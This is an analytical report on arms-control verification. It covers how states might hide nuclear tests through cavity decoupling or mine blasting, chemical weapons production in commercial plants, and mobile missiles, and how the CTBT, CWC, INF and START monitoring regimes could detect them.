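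In another chapter of the later study, *Potential Technical Advances from Nuclear-Explosion Testing* (2012), the National Research Council found no new technical developments that would make evasion easier. Its seismologists said that in hard rock, a cautious evader should assume a decoupling factor of no more than 10 to 20 and should not attempt a test larger than half a kiloton.

All these limits describe what an evader could count on hiding, and they barely constrain very small tests. The National Research Council acknowledged that nobody could rule out very low-yield tests at Novaya Zemlya or China's Lop Nur without access to the sites.

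### When the obstacles multiply

A long list of obstacles is persuasive because small risks add up. An evader with a 90 per cent chance of overcoming each of six independent obstacles has only a 53 per cent chance of overcoming them all. That figure is too low if the same strengths help the evader with every obstacle.

Suppose an experienced nuclear state has a 98 per cent chance of success at each of the six and an inexperienced one has 60 per cent. The experienced state's chance of succeeding at all six is then 89 per cent, and the other's is 5 per cent. An analyst who takes the average, 79 per cent, and raises it to the sixth power gets 24 per cent. That figure is wrong for both states, and the more dangerous error is underestimating the experienced one, which has the most to gain from a sophisticated test. The 2002 committee recognised the difference in general terms. It concluded that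 Russia and China were best placed to test in secret, though it thought the results would add little to the threat they already posed.

A state that has secretly built a cavity does not have to find another site for its next test, and if the cavity survives, it may not have to dig again either. Multiplying the full list of probabilities once per test would count those obstacles several times. But the risks of a leak, an unexpectedly high yield or seismic detection return with every explosion.

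Some obstacles are linked, so the best choice for overcoming one is a poor choice for another. Going deeper improves containment but makes the cavity harder to build and keep open. Salt muffles the explosion well but lies in seismically quiet regions, where a small signal is conspicuous. An elongated cavity in hard rock is easier to dig than a sphere, but it exposes more cracks to the gas and brings part of the wall closer to the device. Multiplying the separate chances of success would therefore overestimate the evader's overall chance of success.

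There is some historical support for the worry that a capable state could hide a series of tests. After the Soviet Union broke up, seismic archives from Central Asia revealed 26 nuclear explosions at Semipalatinsk, most of them below a kiloton, that Western seismologists had not recognised. The Soviet Union had done the digging and staffing for these repeated tests without drawing attention to them abroad. But Semipalatinsk was a declared test site, where such activity was normal, and Western seismologists missed the tests because they had relied on distant stations. The archived records came from closer stations, of the kind that the monitoring system now uses.

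### The dispute over large cavities

The main advocates of taking larger cavity tests seriously, the specialists Leith and Turnbull, proposed that an evader could use large cavities for tests well above one kiloton. Leith collected examples of big underground openings to show that engineers could build them. Others claimed that tests of 20 or even 50 kilotons were feasible. The National Academy of Sciences rejected both figures on seismic grounds alone. Even a fully decoupled 50-kiloton explosion would produce the seismic signal of a tamped explosion of about 700 tons, far above the detection threshold.

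The National Research Council answered the more moderate claims in 2012, drawing heavily on work by Sykes, the seismologist who had written on test-ban verification with Evernden in 1982. Many of the underground openings Leith had listed were too shallow to be expected to contain a nuclear explosion of useful size. For example, the ice arena that Norway built underground for the 1994 Winter Olympics spans 61 metres, but its roof lies only 25 to 50 metres below the surface. Leith had also assumed that fully decoupling a one-kiloton explosion in hard rock required a cavity with a radius of 20 metres. Later work put the radius at about 25 metres, which roughly doubles the volume. Leith himself had told Sykes about the closure of the Astrakhan cavities.

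By then, specialists broadly agreed that the method was impractical above ten kilotons, so the dispute was about yields between one and ten. The council's seismologists considered tests of that size with decoupling factors of 50 to 100 "not credible" for the countries that most concerned the United States. Part of their case is that no country is known to have tested a nuclear device in a salt cavity dug or washed out by miners. This lack of experience is a strong reason for an evader to hesitate, since a first attempt may fail in public, but it is a weaker reason for a monitor to relax because it does not show that the method would fail.

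Turnbull also claimed that the Soviet Union had tested evasively in mines, on the Kola Peninsula in 1972 and in Ukraine in 1979. The council replied that seismometers had recorded both explosions. The first was 2.1 kilotons, and 47 stations recorded it with a magnitude of 4.6, so nothing had muffled it. The second, of about 0.3 kilotons, is less reassuring, because seismologists published their analysis of its signal only in 1993, a year after *The New York Times* had reported the explosion. A station may therefore hold a record of a test for years without anyone recognising it as one.

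### Hiding a test in mine blasting

An evader can use mining as a cover for both the digging and the ground tremors that a secret test would involve. American industry alone sets off about 30 blasts larger than 50 tons every day, and a few use more than ten kilotons of explosive. In the early 1990s, some experts feared that signals from mines would overwhelm the monitoring system.

But mines seldom fire such a charge all at once. They divide it into units, typically of less than 100 kilograms, and set them off in sequence, which takes tens of seconds for the largest blasts. This practice, called ripple firing, breaks the rock more effectively and shakes the surroundings less. According to the National Research Council, a survey of blasting in the former Soviet Union found signals typically 30 to 100 times weaker than those from a single explosion of the same size.

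A nuclear device releases its energy almost instantly, so it stands out against a drawn-out blast. In a 1993 study, Smith combined records of mine blasts with records of single explosions and looked for features that would reveal the single shot. Smith concluded that the single shot should not exceed 10 per cent of the total explosive if it is to stay hidden. The 2002 committee also used this limit.

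The resulting yield depends on how an analyst applies the rule. The council took one of the strongest routine mining signals, of magnitude 3.9, and calculated that a single tamped explosion of about 200 to 600 tons would match it. A tenth of that is 20 to 60 tons. Elsewhere, the council put the limit at "a few hundred tons" or less. Applying the rule to the amount of explosive in the mining blast gives a still larger yield, such as one kiloton for a ten-kiloton blast. But if ripple firing weakens that blast's signal by a factor of 30 to 100, the signal only matches that of a single explosion of 100 to 330 tons, and the tamped kiloton would be three to ten times stronger than the blast meant to hide it. The lower estimates are therefore safer for large, well-timed blasts.

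An old-fashioned blast fired as a single charge would hide more, but such blasts are rare enough to attract suspicion. The CTBT asks states to report chemical explosions of 300 tonnes or more, but reporting is voluntary, and other parties could not easily check whether a state's explanation was true.

An evader would need a cavity beneath the mine to hide a one-kiloton explosion, and would then face all the difficulties of decoupling. The mine would help to disguise the excavation, but its routine blasts would give analysts many signals to compare with a suspicious one. Surface blasts also produce low-frequency sound that a deep explosion does not, so analysts could compare the sound with the seismic waves to work out how much of a blast was underground. Combining surface blasting with deep excavation could involve thousands of people.

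### The 2026 charge against China

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and using decoupling to hide its tests. He also said that China was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the CTBT. China's foreign ministry called the charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for American testing. Immediately before making the charge, DiNanno had referred to President Trump's October 2025 announcement that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries.

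The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO (2026), responded the same day that its network had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test at that time. On 17 February, the US assistant secretary of state Christopher Yeaw described a signal of magnitude 2.75 at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time. OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reported that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded it from about 450 miles (720 kilometres) away. The CTBTO then confirmed that its network had detected two very small events at that time, 12 seconds apart. It said the network could identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, and that these events were far too small for it to assess their cause with confidence from its data alone.

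The two statements are compatible, because detecting a signal is easier than identifying its source. They also show how much detection depends on knowing when to look. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) estimated that the organisation's reviewed bulletin for the wider region is complete only down to about magnitude 4.0. That corresponds to a tamped explosion of roughly 250 to 400 tons, several times the 2002 committee's threshold for most of Asia. The bulletin could therefore miss a muffled explosion of several kilotons. The limit of one or two kilotons holds in this region only if analysts also use other stations or more sensitive methods.

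Even if the signal came from an explosion, its magnitude says little about the yield. The National Academy of Sciences used two relations for tamped explosions in hard rock, where *m* is the magnitude and *Y* the yield in kilotons:

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

m = 4.4 + log₁₀ Y

The first relation comes from Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk, and the second better suits small explosions at a fixed depth. The Semipalatinsk relation also roughly fits Lop Nur. Waldhauser and colleagues give magnitudes of about 4.5 to 6.5 for underground tests of about 1 to 650 kilotons there, and the relation predicts 4.45 to 6.56. Decoupling by a factor *D* lowers the magnitude by log₁₀ *D*, so an analyst must add that amount to 2.75 before calculating the yield.

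| Decoupling factor | Yield by the Semipalatinsk relation | Yield by the fixed-depth relation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (tamped) | 5 tons | 22 tons |
| 5 | 46 tons | 110 tons |
| 10 | 120 tons | 220 tons |
| 20 | 290 tons | 450 tons |
| 40 | 740 tons | 900 tons |
| 70 | 1,600 tons | 1,600 tons |

The same signal fits yields that differ by a factor of about 300. Geology narrows the range somewhat. Rodgers and Bermudez considered Lop Nur suitable for decoupling because it is built into a salt lake, but the National Research Council found that the test site lacks thick enough salt, and Liang says China's past tests there were in granite or other rock. A decoupling factor of 70 is therefore unlikely. Kitov gives factors of 5 to 10 for chemical explosions in tunnel-like cavities, while the council reported 20 to 40 for chemical explosions in hard rock generally. If the explosion was muffled in rock,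 the yield could be from about 50 to 900 tons. Jewish World Review quotes Yeaw as calling it "impossible" to determine the size from the seismic data.

The source of the signal is also uncertain. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything other than a single explosion. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR, whose findings Liang describes, found compressional waves that were strong relative to the shear waves, as an explosion would produce. But it warned that earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when only one good station records them, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the charge. The CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are about 59 kilometres apart. If those estimates are right, a single explosion cannot explain both events, but locations for such weak signals may be badly wrong. The treaty limits an inspection area to 50 kilometres in any direction,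 so one inspection could not cover both points.

Other open evidence has not settled the matter. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of Lop Nur's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They called the result inconclusive because China could have tested elsewhere on the site or left no visible trace. Kitov reprocessed three days of seismic data to search for signals resembling those of past events, and found 30 possible events, 12 of them on 22 June. Most were in known active areas and at hours that suggested mining. Kitov knew the date of the alleged test but not its time, and did not identify any of the events as the test.

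Better data probably exist. In *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing*, the seismologist Paul Richards argues that China's earthquake-monitoring network could resolve the question, but outsiders have little access to it. US officials have not said whether they hold other evidence, such as intercepted conversations or traces of radioactive gas. Inspections under the treaty will not be available until the treaty enters into force.

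On 30 September 2026, the United States set off chemical explosives underground. The Straits Times (2026), in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*, reports that the purpose was to help the country detect low-yield nuclear explosions. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links it to the kind of testing the United States alleges in China. Such experiments could narrow the range of decoupling factors for tunnels, although analysts would still have to work out how far results from chemical explosives apply to a nuclear device.

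## Hiding chemical weapons production inside commercial industry

A state that makes chemical weapons in a commercial plant may be able to show inspectors the buildings, the equipment and even the products, as long as they all look like lawful business. This is possible because much of chemistry is dual use, meaning it has both permitted and prohibited uses. Several chemical weapons began as pesticides or medicines. By contrast, a state hiding a nuclear test has to weaken or mask a signal that has no innocent explanation once seismologists identify it.

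The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, therefore bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose. It prohibits any toxic chemical or ingredient unless a state intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Tucker's *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban* explains that this wording also covers chemicals nobody has invented yet.

The ban on chemical weapons is much wider than the system for checking it, because inspectors cannot check the purpose of every chemical in the world. Routine inspections instead rely on three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that states have made for weapons in the past. The schedules range from chemicals with no significant commercial use to those that industry uses in large quantities. States must declare plants that make listed chemicals above set amounts, and the treaty body, the Organisation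 for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), then inspects those plants.

Bookkeeping is also less useful for chemicals than for nuclear material, which inspectors track by comparing a plant's records with measurements to see whether any is missing. *Verification of a Chemical Weapons Convention* (Mullen, 1990) drew lessons from nuclear inspections and warned that this method has limits in the chemical industry. Chemicals change into other substances as a plant processes them. *A Systems Approach to Chemical Weapons Verification* (Apt and Markin, 1990) adds that measurements in some bulk plants are so imprecise that a small diversion would fall within the margin of error. Mullen suggested relying more on automatic measurements in the production line, cameras and seals, and random inspections at short notice.

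### The 1994 panel and its scenarios

As the United States prepared to ratify the convention, its Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned *Chemical Weapons Convention Verifiability Assessment* (Mengel, Dee and colleagues, 1994) from EAI Corporation, a contractor. The assessment's six-member panel included Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, and Leo Zeftel, who had spent 38 years at the chemical company DuPont and had taken part in trial inspections. William Dee, an Army specialist in chemical munitions, had inspected Iraqi weapons sites for the United Nations.

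The panel assumed that the evader wanted to keep or build an offensive chemical weapons capability. It wrote two scenarios about storage, eight about production, and one each about the destruction of old weapons, an alleged attack and the treaty's exception for law enforcement. For each scenario, it first asked what the treaty's provisions could achieve, and then what photographs from American satellites would add. It did not count on other intelligence, because the availability of such intelligence would vary from case to case. The panel also assumed sound procedures and skilled inspectors, so its unfavourable verdicts apply even when the regime works as intended.

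In one scenario, a state leaves a weapons store out of its declaration. The OPCW has no way to find such a store, and the panel expected satellite photographs to be inconclusive. Even if other intelligence justified a challenge inspection, a guilty state would probably refuse or restrict access. The panel concluded that nothing could reliably deter this violation or detect and confirm it, although the possibility of a challenge inspection might discourage some states. A store can stay hidden for years. AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that dozens of munitions were found with the support of the Syrian authorities.

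The panel was more optimistic about verification when a state declares a munitions store but hides some chemical munitions there among conventional ones. Satellites don't help, because the site is already known. But inspectors can use instruments that distinguish chemical from conventional munitions without opening them, and the panel thought this might deter the violation. It recommended testing a statistically significant sample.

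The required sample is easy to estimate. If a fraction *f* of the munitions in a large store are chemical ones in disguise, and inspectors test *n* at random with a reliable instrument, the probability of finding at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

When one munition in 20 is chemical, inspectors need about 60 tests for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. They need about 300 tests for the same chance when the proportion is one in 100. The calculation works because inspectors have a known set of objects to sample and a physical difference to look for.

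Inspectors have no such difference to look for when a declared commercial plant makes more of a listed ingredient than it reports, because the plant has lawful reasons to make the chemical and they expect to find it there. The panel considered the treaty's provisions inadequate for this case, did not expect intelligence to help, and found "no practical ways" to detect the excess production. Even an undeclared stock of the ingredient would be a violation only if the OPCW decided that the quantity was excessive and that the state had failed to justify it.

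The panel was more confident about former weapons plants and destruction sites. It judged the provisions adequate to deter and detect a restart at a declared weapons plant that had shut down. It called diversion from a destruction site impractical if inspectors used all their powers, since those sites would have permanent inspectors, instruments and guarded stocks. An investigation of an alleged attack could succeed if inspectors took samples promptly, but the accused state might control the territory and keep them out.

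The law-enforcement scenario raised a legal problem because the treaty permits toxic chemicals for policing without defining which ones. A state could therefore stockpile a military agent and claim that it was for the police. The panel saw no apparent violation unless the state intended to use the chemicals in war, and the OPCW would struggle to prove that intention. The delivery method could still reveal it, since artillery shells would be hard to justify for police use.

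Inspectors could recognise the weapons in an undeclared store if they knew where to look, but at a declared commercial plant they cannot easily show that the output is unlawful. Better satellites might help to find the store but would do little about the plant. For the plant, the panel recommended methods for tracking chemicals from raw material to finished product, and training inspectors to estimate total stocks.

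### From a chemical to a usable weapon

The panel was confident mainly because making a toxic chemical does not by itself give a state a weapon. The state must also fill and seal munitions, store them, and provide safety equipment and guards, and each step gives the monitor another chance to notice something. The panel thought the number of activities and the time they took would improve the chances of detecting even a small hidden plant, which no routine inspection would reach.

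The strength of this argument depends on how visible each step is. If an evader needs five steps and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of exposure, the overall chance of exposure is 67 per cent, but it falls below 10 per cent if the chance at each step is only 2 per cent. The panel did not estimate these probabilities, and its verdict on undeclared stores suggests that one of the steps, storage, may add little to the overall chance.

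The steps also affect one another. Filling munitions where the chemical is made enlarges the site and makes it more likely to attract attention, while filling them elsewhere means transporting a dangerous chemical. An evader can reduce one of these risks only by accepting more of the other, so the full cycle does constrain a state that wants a large, ready arsenal.

A state that wants only a small stock is less constrained, because it needs fewer munitions, less storage and fewer guards. The panel considered an evader that used one or more small undeclared plants, below the size at which the treaty requires a declaration. Such a plant would be easy to dismantle and to clean, at least partly. The panel concluded that this gave a small country an opportunity to acquire an offensive capability, so the monitor cannot assume that plants below the declaration threshold are unimportant.

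The argument is even weaker against a state that only wants to be able to start production quickly later. In another of the panel's scenarios, the evader makes ingredients at an undeclared commercial site and stores them until it decides to produce weapons, so there are no filled munitions to find before then. Around the treaty's tenth anniversary in 2007, Tucker thought that flexible manufacturing equipment had made such a delay more practical. He judged the ability to produce weapons at short notice "much more difficult to detect and monitor" than a standing stockpile.

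An evader that postpones the conspicuous steps must still complete them before it has a usable weapon, and it may have to do so during a crisis, while other states are watching closely. But once it starts, the monitor has much less time to notice and respond, so a detection probability calculated over several years of stockpiling would be too high for this evader.

### Breaking a scheme into actions

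The panel reached its verdicts by judging whole scenarios. Four years earlier, Apt and Markin of Los Alamos National Laboratory had proposed a more detailed procedure for designing inspections. It begins by setting how much material inspectors must be able to detect, with what probability and how quickly. The time limit matters for the quick-start case, in which a late discovery may be useless.

Analysts next describe the site and write technically credible scenarios for cheating there. They divide each scenario into the actions needed to obtain the weapon or its ingredients and the actions needed to deceive inspectors. For each important location in the plant, they list the possible inspection activities and the actions each could reveal. They then look for the cheapest combination of activities that meets the original requirements, and revise the plan if none does.

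Apt and Markin illustrated this with secret production at a declared industrial plant. They divided the scheme into nine actions and considered inspections in five areas, from deliveries to shipping. For example, cameras might record unusual activity in a storage area. The deception itself can create evidence, since a review of shipping papers might expose false documents and protected instruments might reveal tampering. Designers can also compare the actions with the inspections to find gaps in the inspection plan, meaning actions that no inspection can reveal.

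An unusual reading or a false document does not prove that a state has a weapons programme. The 1994 panel noted that a state could explain an undeclared chemical as the remains of earlier production or admit to an administrative error in its declaration. Apt and Markin therefore judged a verification system partly by its risk of false alarms, as well as by how much it intruded on the plant's work and whether it might expose commercial or military secrets.

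Their test of credibility is also mainly technical. It covers whether a scheme is feasible but not whether it is worth the evader's trouble, which is the other half of the Office of Technology Assessment's standard for nuclear tests. The contractor JAYCOR added the question of motive in its 1991 "adversarial analysis" of an Army research centre's preliminary plans for monitoring the chemical treaty.

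JAYCOR's *Compliance monitoring for the chemical weapons convention preliminary operational concepts* describes an analysis of how an adversary might cheat, deceive the monitoring system or find a way around it, and what it would hope to gain. Analysts assess the politics and strategy of the states that might break the treaty, identify weaknesses in the system, and estimate the effect of exploiting them, both in words and in numbers. They then report how well various deceptive practices might work and recommend ways to make the system harder to deceive. Studying motives helps them distinguish an evader that wants a large arsenal from one that wants a quick start, although both may use the same kind of plant.

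### Routine inspections in practice

The treaty's negotiators knew that the lists would leave gaps, so they added inspections of other chemical plants that might be able to make weapons, sampling during inspections, challenge inspections, and a duty on each government to police its own industry. Tucker found that member states had not used any of these four measures effectively.

By November 2006, 77 states had declared 5,225 of these other plants, more than five times the number that made listed chemicals. About 10 to 15 per cent of them, or roughly 520 to 780 plants, had flexible equipment that could make weapons or their ingredients. The OPCW inspected only a small fraction of the 5,225 each year. In 2005, its inspectors spent about 15 per cent of their time on industry, with 1,272 working days at these plants and 1,379 at plants handling listed chemicals. They spent 15,519 days monitoring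 the destruction of old weapons.

Tucker wanted to monitor the destruction of chemical weapons with more remote equipment so that inspectors could be sent to industrial plants instead. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board also recommended inspecting more of the other plants and finding a better way to choose the riskiest ones. Some developing countries objected because they would receive more of the inspections. Pakistan argued in 2003 that attention to relatively harmless chemicals should not reduce attention to the listed ones.

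According to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, the OPCW completed the destruction of all declared stockpiles in 2023, and its focus has shifted to preventing new weapons. This ended the work at destruction sites, which had taken most of the inspectors' time in 2005. Selecting plants for inspection by risk can make industry inspections more effective, but only if the evader's plant looks risky.

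Sampling could help inspectors check whether a plant makes what its records show. The treaty requires it for spot checks at plants making chemicals on the second list, but inspectors seldom did it in the first decade. Some states claimed, without legal basis, that it was voluntary. In 2006, the OPCW began an 18-month trial to increase the use of sampling. The United States forbade inspectors to take samples out of the country, which prevented foreign laboratories from confirming a disputed result.

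Companies feared that chemical analysis would reveal trade secrets. Tucker thought that they exaggerated the danger, since the OPCW had handled large amounts of confidential information without a significant breach. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993) had identified the conflict between gathering enough information for verification and protecting business information. One compromise was software that compares a sample only with a database of listed chemicals and their breakdown products, and hides everything else from the inspector. This protects an honest company but also prevents inspectors from identifying a banned weapon that is not on the lists.

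### Challenge inspections and managed access

Challenge inspections were supposed to make up for these limits, because they can reach sites that a state has never declared. Tucker considered them the only means within the treaty of detecting a weapon made from an unlisted chemical at an undeclared plant.

The inspected state has a right to managed access, so it can restrict what inspectors see or measure to protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. For example, it may ask for the same limited software. The restrictions must still allow the inspectors to do their job. If they are looking for a new kind of weapon, they can insist on a full analysis, and if the state refuses, they can report that it prevented them from doing their job.

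The 1994 panel thought that a challenge inspection would have a high probability of exposing an undeclared weapons plant if inspectors got enough access. It was much less hopeful about commercial plants making weapons ingredients, where restricted access and plausible explanations could prevent a firm conclusion. It advised the challenging state to request as small an inspection area as possible, to give the other side fewer grounds for keeping inspectors out.

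Refusing all access is a violation, so a guilty state risks less by using managed access, which lets it limit what inspectors see. It can close a room by claiming to protect a trade secret, the same reason an honest state might give. The OPCW's Executive Council, made up of member states, then has to judge whether the state is hiding a weapons programme.

No party had requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the treaty entered into force, and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), and no request has been reported since. The United States had publicly accused China, Iran, Russia and Sudan of violations by the time of Tucker's review, but had not used the procedure against any of them. A state that requests an inspection may have to reveal secret intelligence, and the accused state may retaliate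 by demanding access to one of the requester's sensitive sites. If inspectors found nothing, a guilty state would look innocent. Tucker warned that each year without a request would make the first one politically harder.

States have asked the OPCW for special missions instead of challenge inspections, including in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and Britain. These missions concerned the use or threatened use of toxic chemicals, so they provide little evidence of how well a challenge inspection would uncover secret production in a commercial plant. Training exercises provide some practice, but there is no record of real cases from which to estimate the probability of detection.

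Delays to inspections could also help an evader. By 31 May 2025, 51 of the 193 parties had not told the OPCW where inspectors could enter the country, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies inspectors could use. Another 20 had given no usable answer about visas. The OPCW warned that such gaps could seriously affect its ability to respond promptly. Speed matters most for the small plants the 1994 panel worried about, because an evader could dismantle them before inspectors arrived.

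The treaty also allows a party to ask for clarification without requesting an inspection. On 5 March 2026, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain jointly asked Russia for clarification under this procedure, and Russia replied eight days later. The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records that in May France submitted a further letter about the exchange. The procedure lets states press a concern formally, but it relies on the accused government's answers and does not give inspectors access to a site.

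## Hidden mobile missiles and the monitoring rules of the INF and START treaties

A nuclear missile has no commercial use, so inspectors who find one in the wrong place do not have to determine its purpose, as they do with a chemical. The difficulty is counting the missiles. In the 1980s, American planners feared that the Soviet Union would put missiles on trucks or trains, build or keep more than it declared, and never show more than the permitted number at one time.

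Two treaties contained rules against hiding mobile missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 limited longer-range weapons but let both countries keep mobile intercontinental missiles. Finding a single banned missile was therefore enough to prove a violation of the INF Treaty, while under START the monitor also had to show that the missile exceeded the limit.

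### Why satellites can count silos but not trucks

The SALT agreements of the 1970s limited missile launchers, which were then mostly large underground silos. Satellites could photograph the silos, so their number was a reasonable guide to the number of missiles ready to fire. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1990) explains why launcher counts are a poorer guide for mobile missiles. Countries make missiles mobile so that an enemy cannot find and destroy them in a first strike, but this also makes them hard for monitors to find. Mobile missiles travel in sealed canisters and need only small, simple launch facilities. A missile in a warehouse may therefore be nearly as useful as one on a launcher, so monitors have to account for spare missiles too.

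The United States at first wanted START to ban mobile missiles, which would have made monitoring easier. But by 1990 the Soviet Union already had 240 of them among its 1,373 intercontinental missiles. A Soviet military note that Podvig (2021) translated argues for keeping both the road and rail versions. Mobile missiles also make cheating less rewarding, because if one side's missiles can survive a surprise attack, a few hundred extra warheads on the other side may not threaten them.

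The Office of Technology Assessment described two ways to cheat with mobile missiles. In "hot bunking", a term for sharing a bed in shifts, illegal launchers and their missiles take turns with legal ones at the same bases, so no base ever holds more than its permitted number. In the other, the evader stores extra missiles and launchers and brings them out only when it openly abandons the treaty. Rail missiles suit this scheme because the evader can attach extra launcher cars to trains that already have crews and support cars.

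### What a secret force would need

A hidden missile, like a stock of toxic chemicals, is only part of a usable weapon. The evader also needs a launcher, a warhead, a trained crew, maintenance, and enough flight tests to trust the design. *A Network Methodology For Evaluation Of Treaty Verification Options* (Edmunds and Strait, 1989) represented such steps as a network of possible routes. The INF and START treaties dealt with some of these needs much more fully than others.

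| Need | INF Treaty | START |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | Ban on production, declaration and destruction of existing missiles, monitoring at the factory gate | Monitoring at the factory gate, serial numbers, limits on spare missiles |
| Launchers and bases | Destruction of launchers, short-notice visits to former bases | Confined deployment areas, notified movements, open display on request |
| Warheads | No duty to destroy them | Limits on the number each missile may carry, with inspections of a sample |
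| Crews, training and maintenance | No lawful units in which to hide them | Inspections of bases that lawful missiles also use |
| Flight tests | Ban | Advance notice and access to the missile's radio data |

The case for the INF Treaty relied heavily on the difficulty of keeping a hidden missile force usable. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988) includes a speech by Paul Nitze, President Reagan's arms control adviser. Nitze admitted that nobody could guarantee that the Soviet Union had not hidden a missile on its territory. But he argued that it could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without the United States noticing, so the force would lose its military value.

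This argument is weaker under START, although people often applied it to both treaties. A hidden missile of a permitted type is identical to lawful missiles that the country still tests. Crews can train on the lawful ones, and the same workshops can service both. The Office of Technology Assessment cited this shared infrastructure when explaining why a total ban is simpler to monitor than a numerical limit.

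Warheads were the largest gap in the INF Treaty. Senator Jesse Helms complained that the Soviet Union could unscrew them from banned missiles and attach them to others. Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci replied that destroying the nuclear material was a "virtual impossibility" and that reusing the warheads would require some redesign and testing. The treaty therefore had to control nuclear weapons by controlling the missiles that carried them.

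### The factory gate at Votkinsk

When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, they exchanged lists of the missiles to be destroyed, 859 American and 1,836 Soviet. Inspectors could count the declared missiles, watch their destruction, confirm that none remained at the end, and return to former missile sites at short notice. These inspections covered only listed sites, and the treaty used a different method to stop the Soviet Union from making new missiles.

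The most important banned missile was the SS-20, a mobile weapon with three warheads that could reach Western Europe. The Soviet Union had assembled it at Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow, and was still assembling the permitted SS-25 intercontinental missile at the same plant. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the two missiles had similar first stages, canisters and railcars. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, but their second stages differed in length by only 20 centimetres. A satellite photograph of a railcar leaving Votkinsk could not show which missile was inside.

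The INF Treaty let each side station up to 30 inspectors at one plant, day and night, for up to 13 years. Colonel Douglas Englund led the first 24 Americans to Votkinsk on 2 July 1988. They could patrol the perimeter and check any railcar large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile, but they could not enter the plant. Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II. The arrangement depended on the similarity between the two Soviet missiles. If the Soviet Union went 12 months without assembling similar missiles at any time after the second year, both sides would lose the right to monitor a plant.

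The Americans installed a large X-ray machine at the gate. Smithson explains in *Still Rudderless* that the machine examined two thin slices of each canister to check for an SS-20 first stage, including one hidden inside the shell of an SS-25 stage. American officials refused to rely on markings painted on the outside. The Americans could also have canisters opened eight times a year and measure the missile inside.

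Those openings would not have been enough alone. If the plant had shipped 80 missiles a year, including four SS-20s in SS-25 canisters, and inspectors had opened eight canisters a year at random, they would have had about a 35 per cent chance of finding an SS-20 in the first year and an 88 per cent chance over five years. But because the SS-20 was banned outright, a single discovery in any year would have exposed the whole scheme.

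The method also requires the monitor to check every shipment. In March 1990, a railcar carrying an intercontinental missile left Votkinsk during a dispute over the X-ray system. Lifflander (2015) calls the episode a rare low point in carrying out the treaty. A few such departures could undo years of monitoring, because the inspectors would no longer know what had left the plant.

### From identifying missiles to counting them

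Monitors at Votkinsk had only to confirm under the INF Treaty that a missile was not an SS-20, but START limited mobile intercontinental missiles, so the monitors who stayed on had to count them. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2021), monitoring at Votkinsk and Magna helped to verify the limits on both deployed and spare mobile missiles. The treaty text, which Equipo Nizkor reproduces, counts the first stage of a missile as a whole missile if a country stores that type in pieces, so an evader could not keep spare missiles out of the count by leaving them unassembled.

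A factory is a good place to count because there are few of them and every new missile has to leave one. If monitors see each missile leave, they can keep a running account:

missiles now = missiles at the start + missiles produced − missiles destroyed − missiles used in tests

Serial numbers link this account to the missiles in the field. They let inspectors at a base check whether each missile is one that the other side has declared. A simple count can confirm only that the base holds no more missiles than it should, and hot bunking is designed to pass that test.

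For example, a country might rotate 10 illegal missiles evenly with 100 legal ones, keeping 100 in garrison at any time. Inspectors who read 10 serial numbers at random would have roughly a 60 per cent chance of finding a missile that is not on the list. Over two such visits, the chance would be about 85 per cent. This assumes that the evader cannot remove the illegal missiles before the inspectors arrive or forge the numbers. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that a cheater might spend a great deal to counterfeit even a few tags, the identifying marks then under study.

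START also required each country to keep its mobile missiles in declared deployment areas and give notice before moving them out. On request, a country also had to display launchers in the open so that the other side could count them by satellite. The Office of Technology Assessment had considered a stricter rule, under which a country would announce every departure from a base, but expected that negotiators would not adopt it. The adopted rules were part of a wider verification system, for which the Federation of American Scientists' *START* (1991) lists twelve types of inspection and exhibition, along with data exchanges and permanent monitoring where mobile missiles were assembled.

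Confining mobile missiles to declared areas makes a single sighting much more useful to the monitor. If missiles may leave those areas only when their owner gives notice, an unannounced missile anywhere else is a violation, however many the country has. Without such a rule, a satellite photograph of a missile on a forest road would not prove a violation, because the missile could be one the treaty allows. The monitor would have to see more than the permitted number at once.

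Suppose an evader has 50 hidden launchers, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of being seen outside the permitted areas and recognised. The monitor has about a 39 per cent chance of at least one sighting in one year and 92 per cent over five years. Without the rule restricting missiles to permitted areas, the missiles in the same photographs would appear lawful. The evader can avoid sightings by never moving the launchers, but then its crews cannot practise with them.

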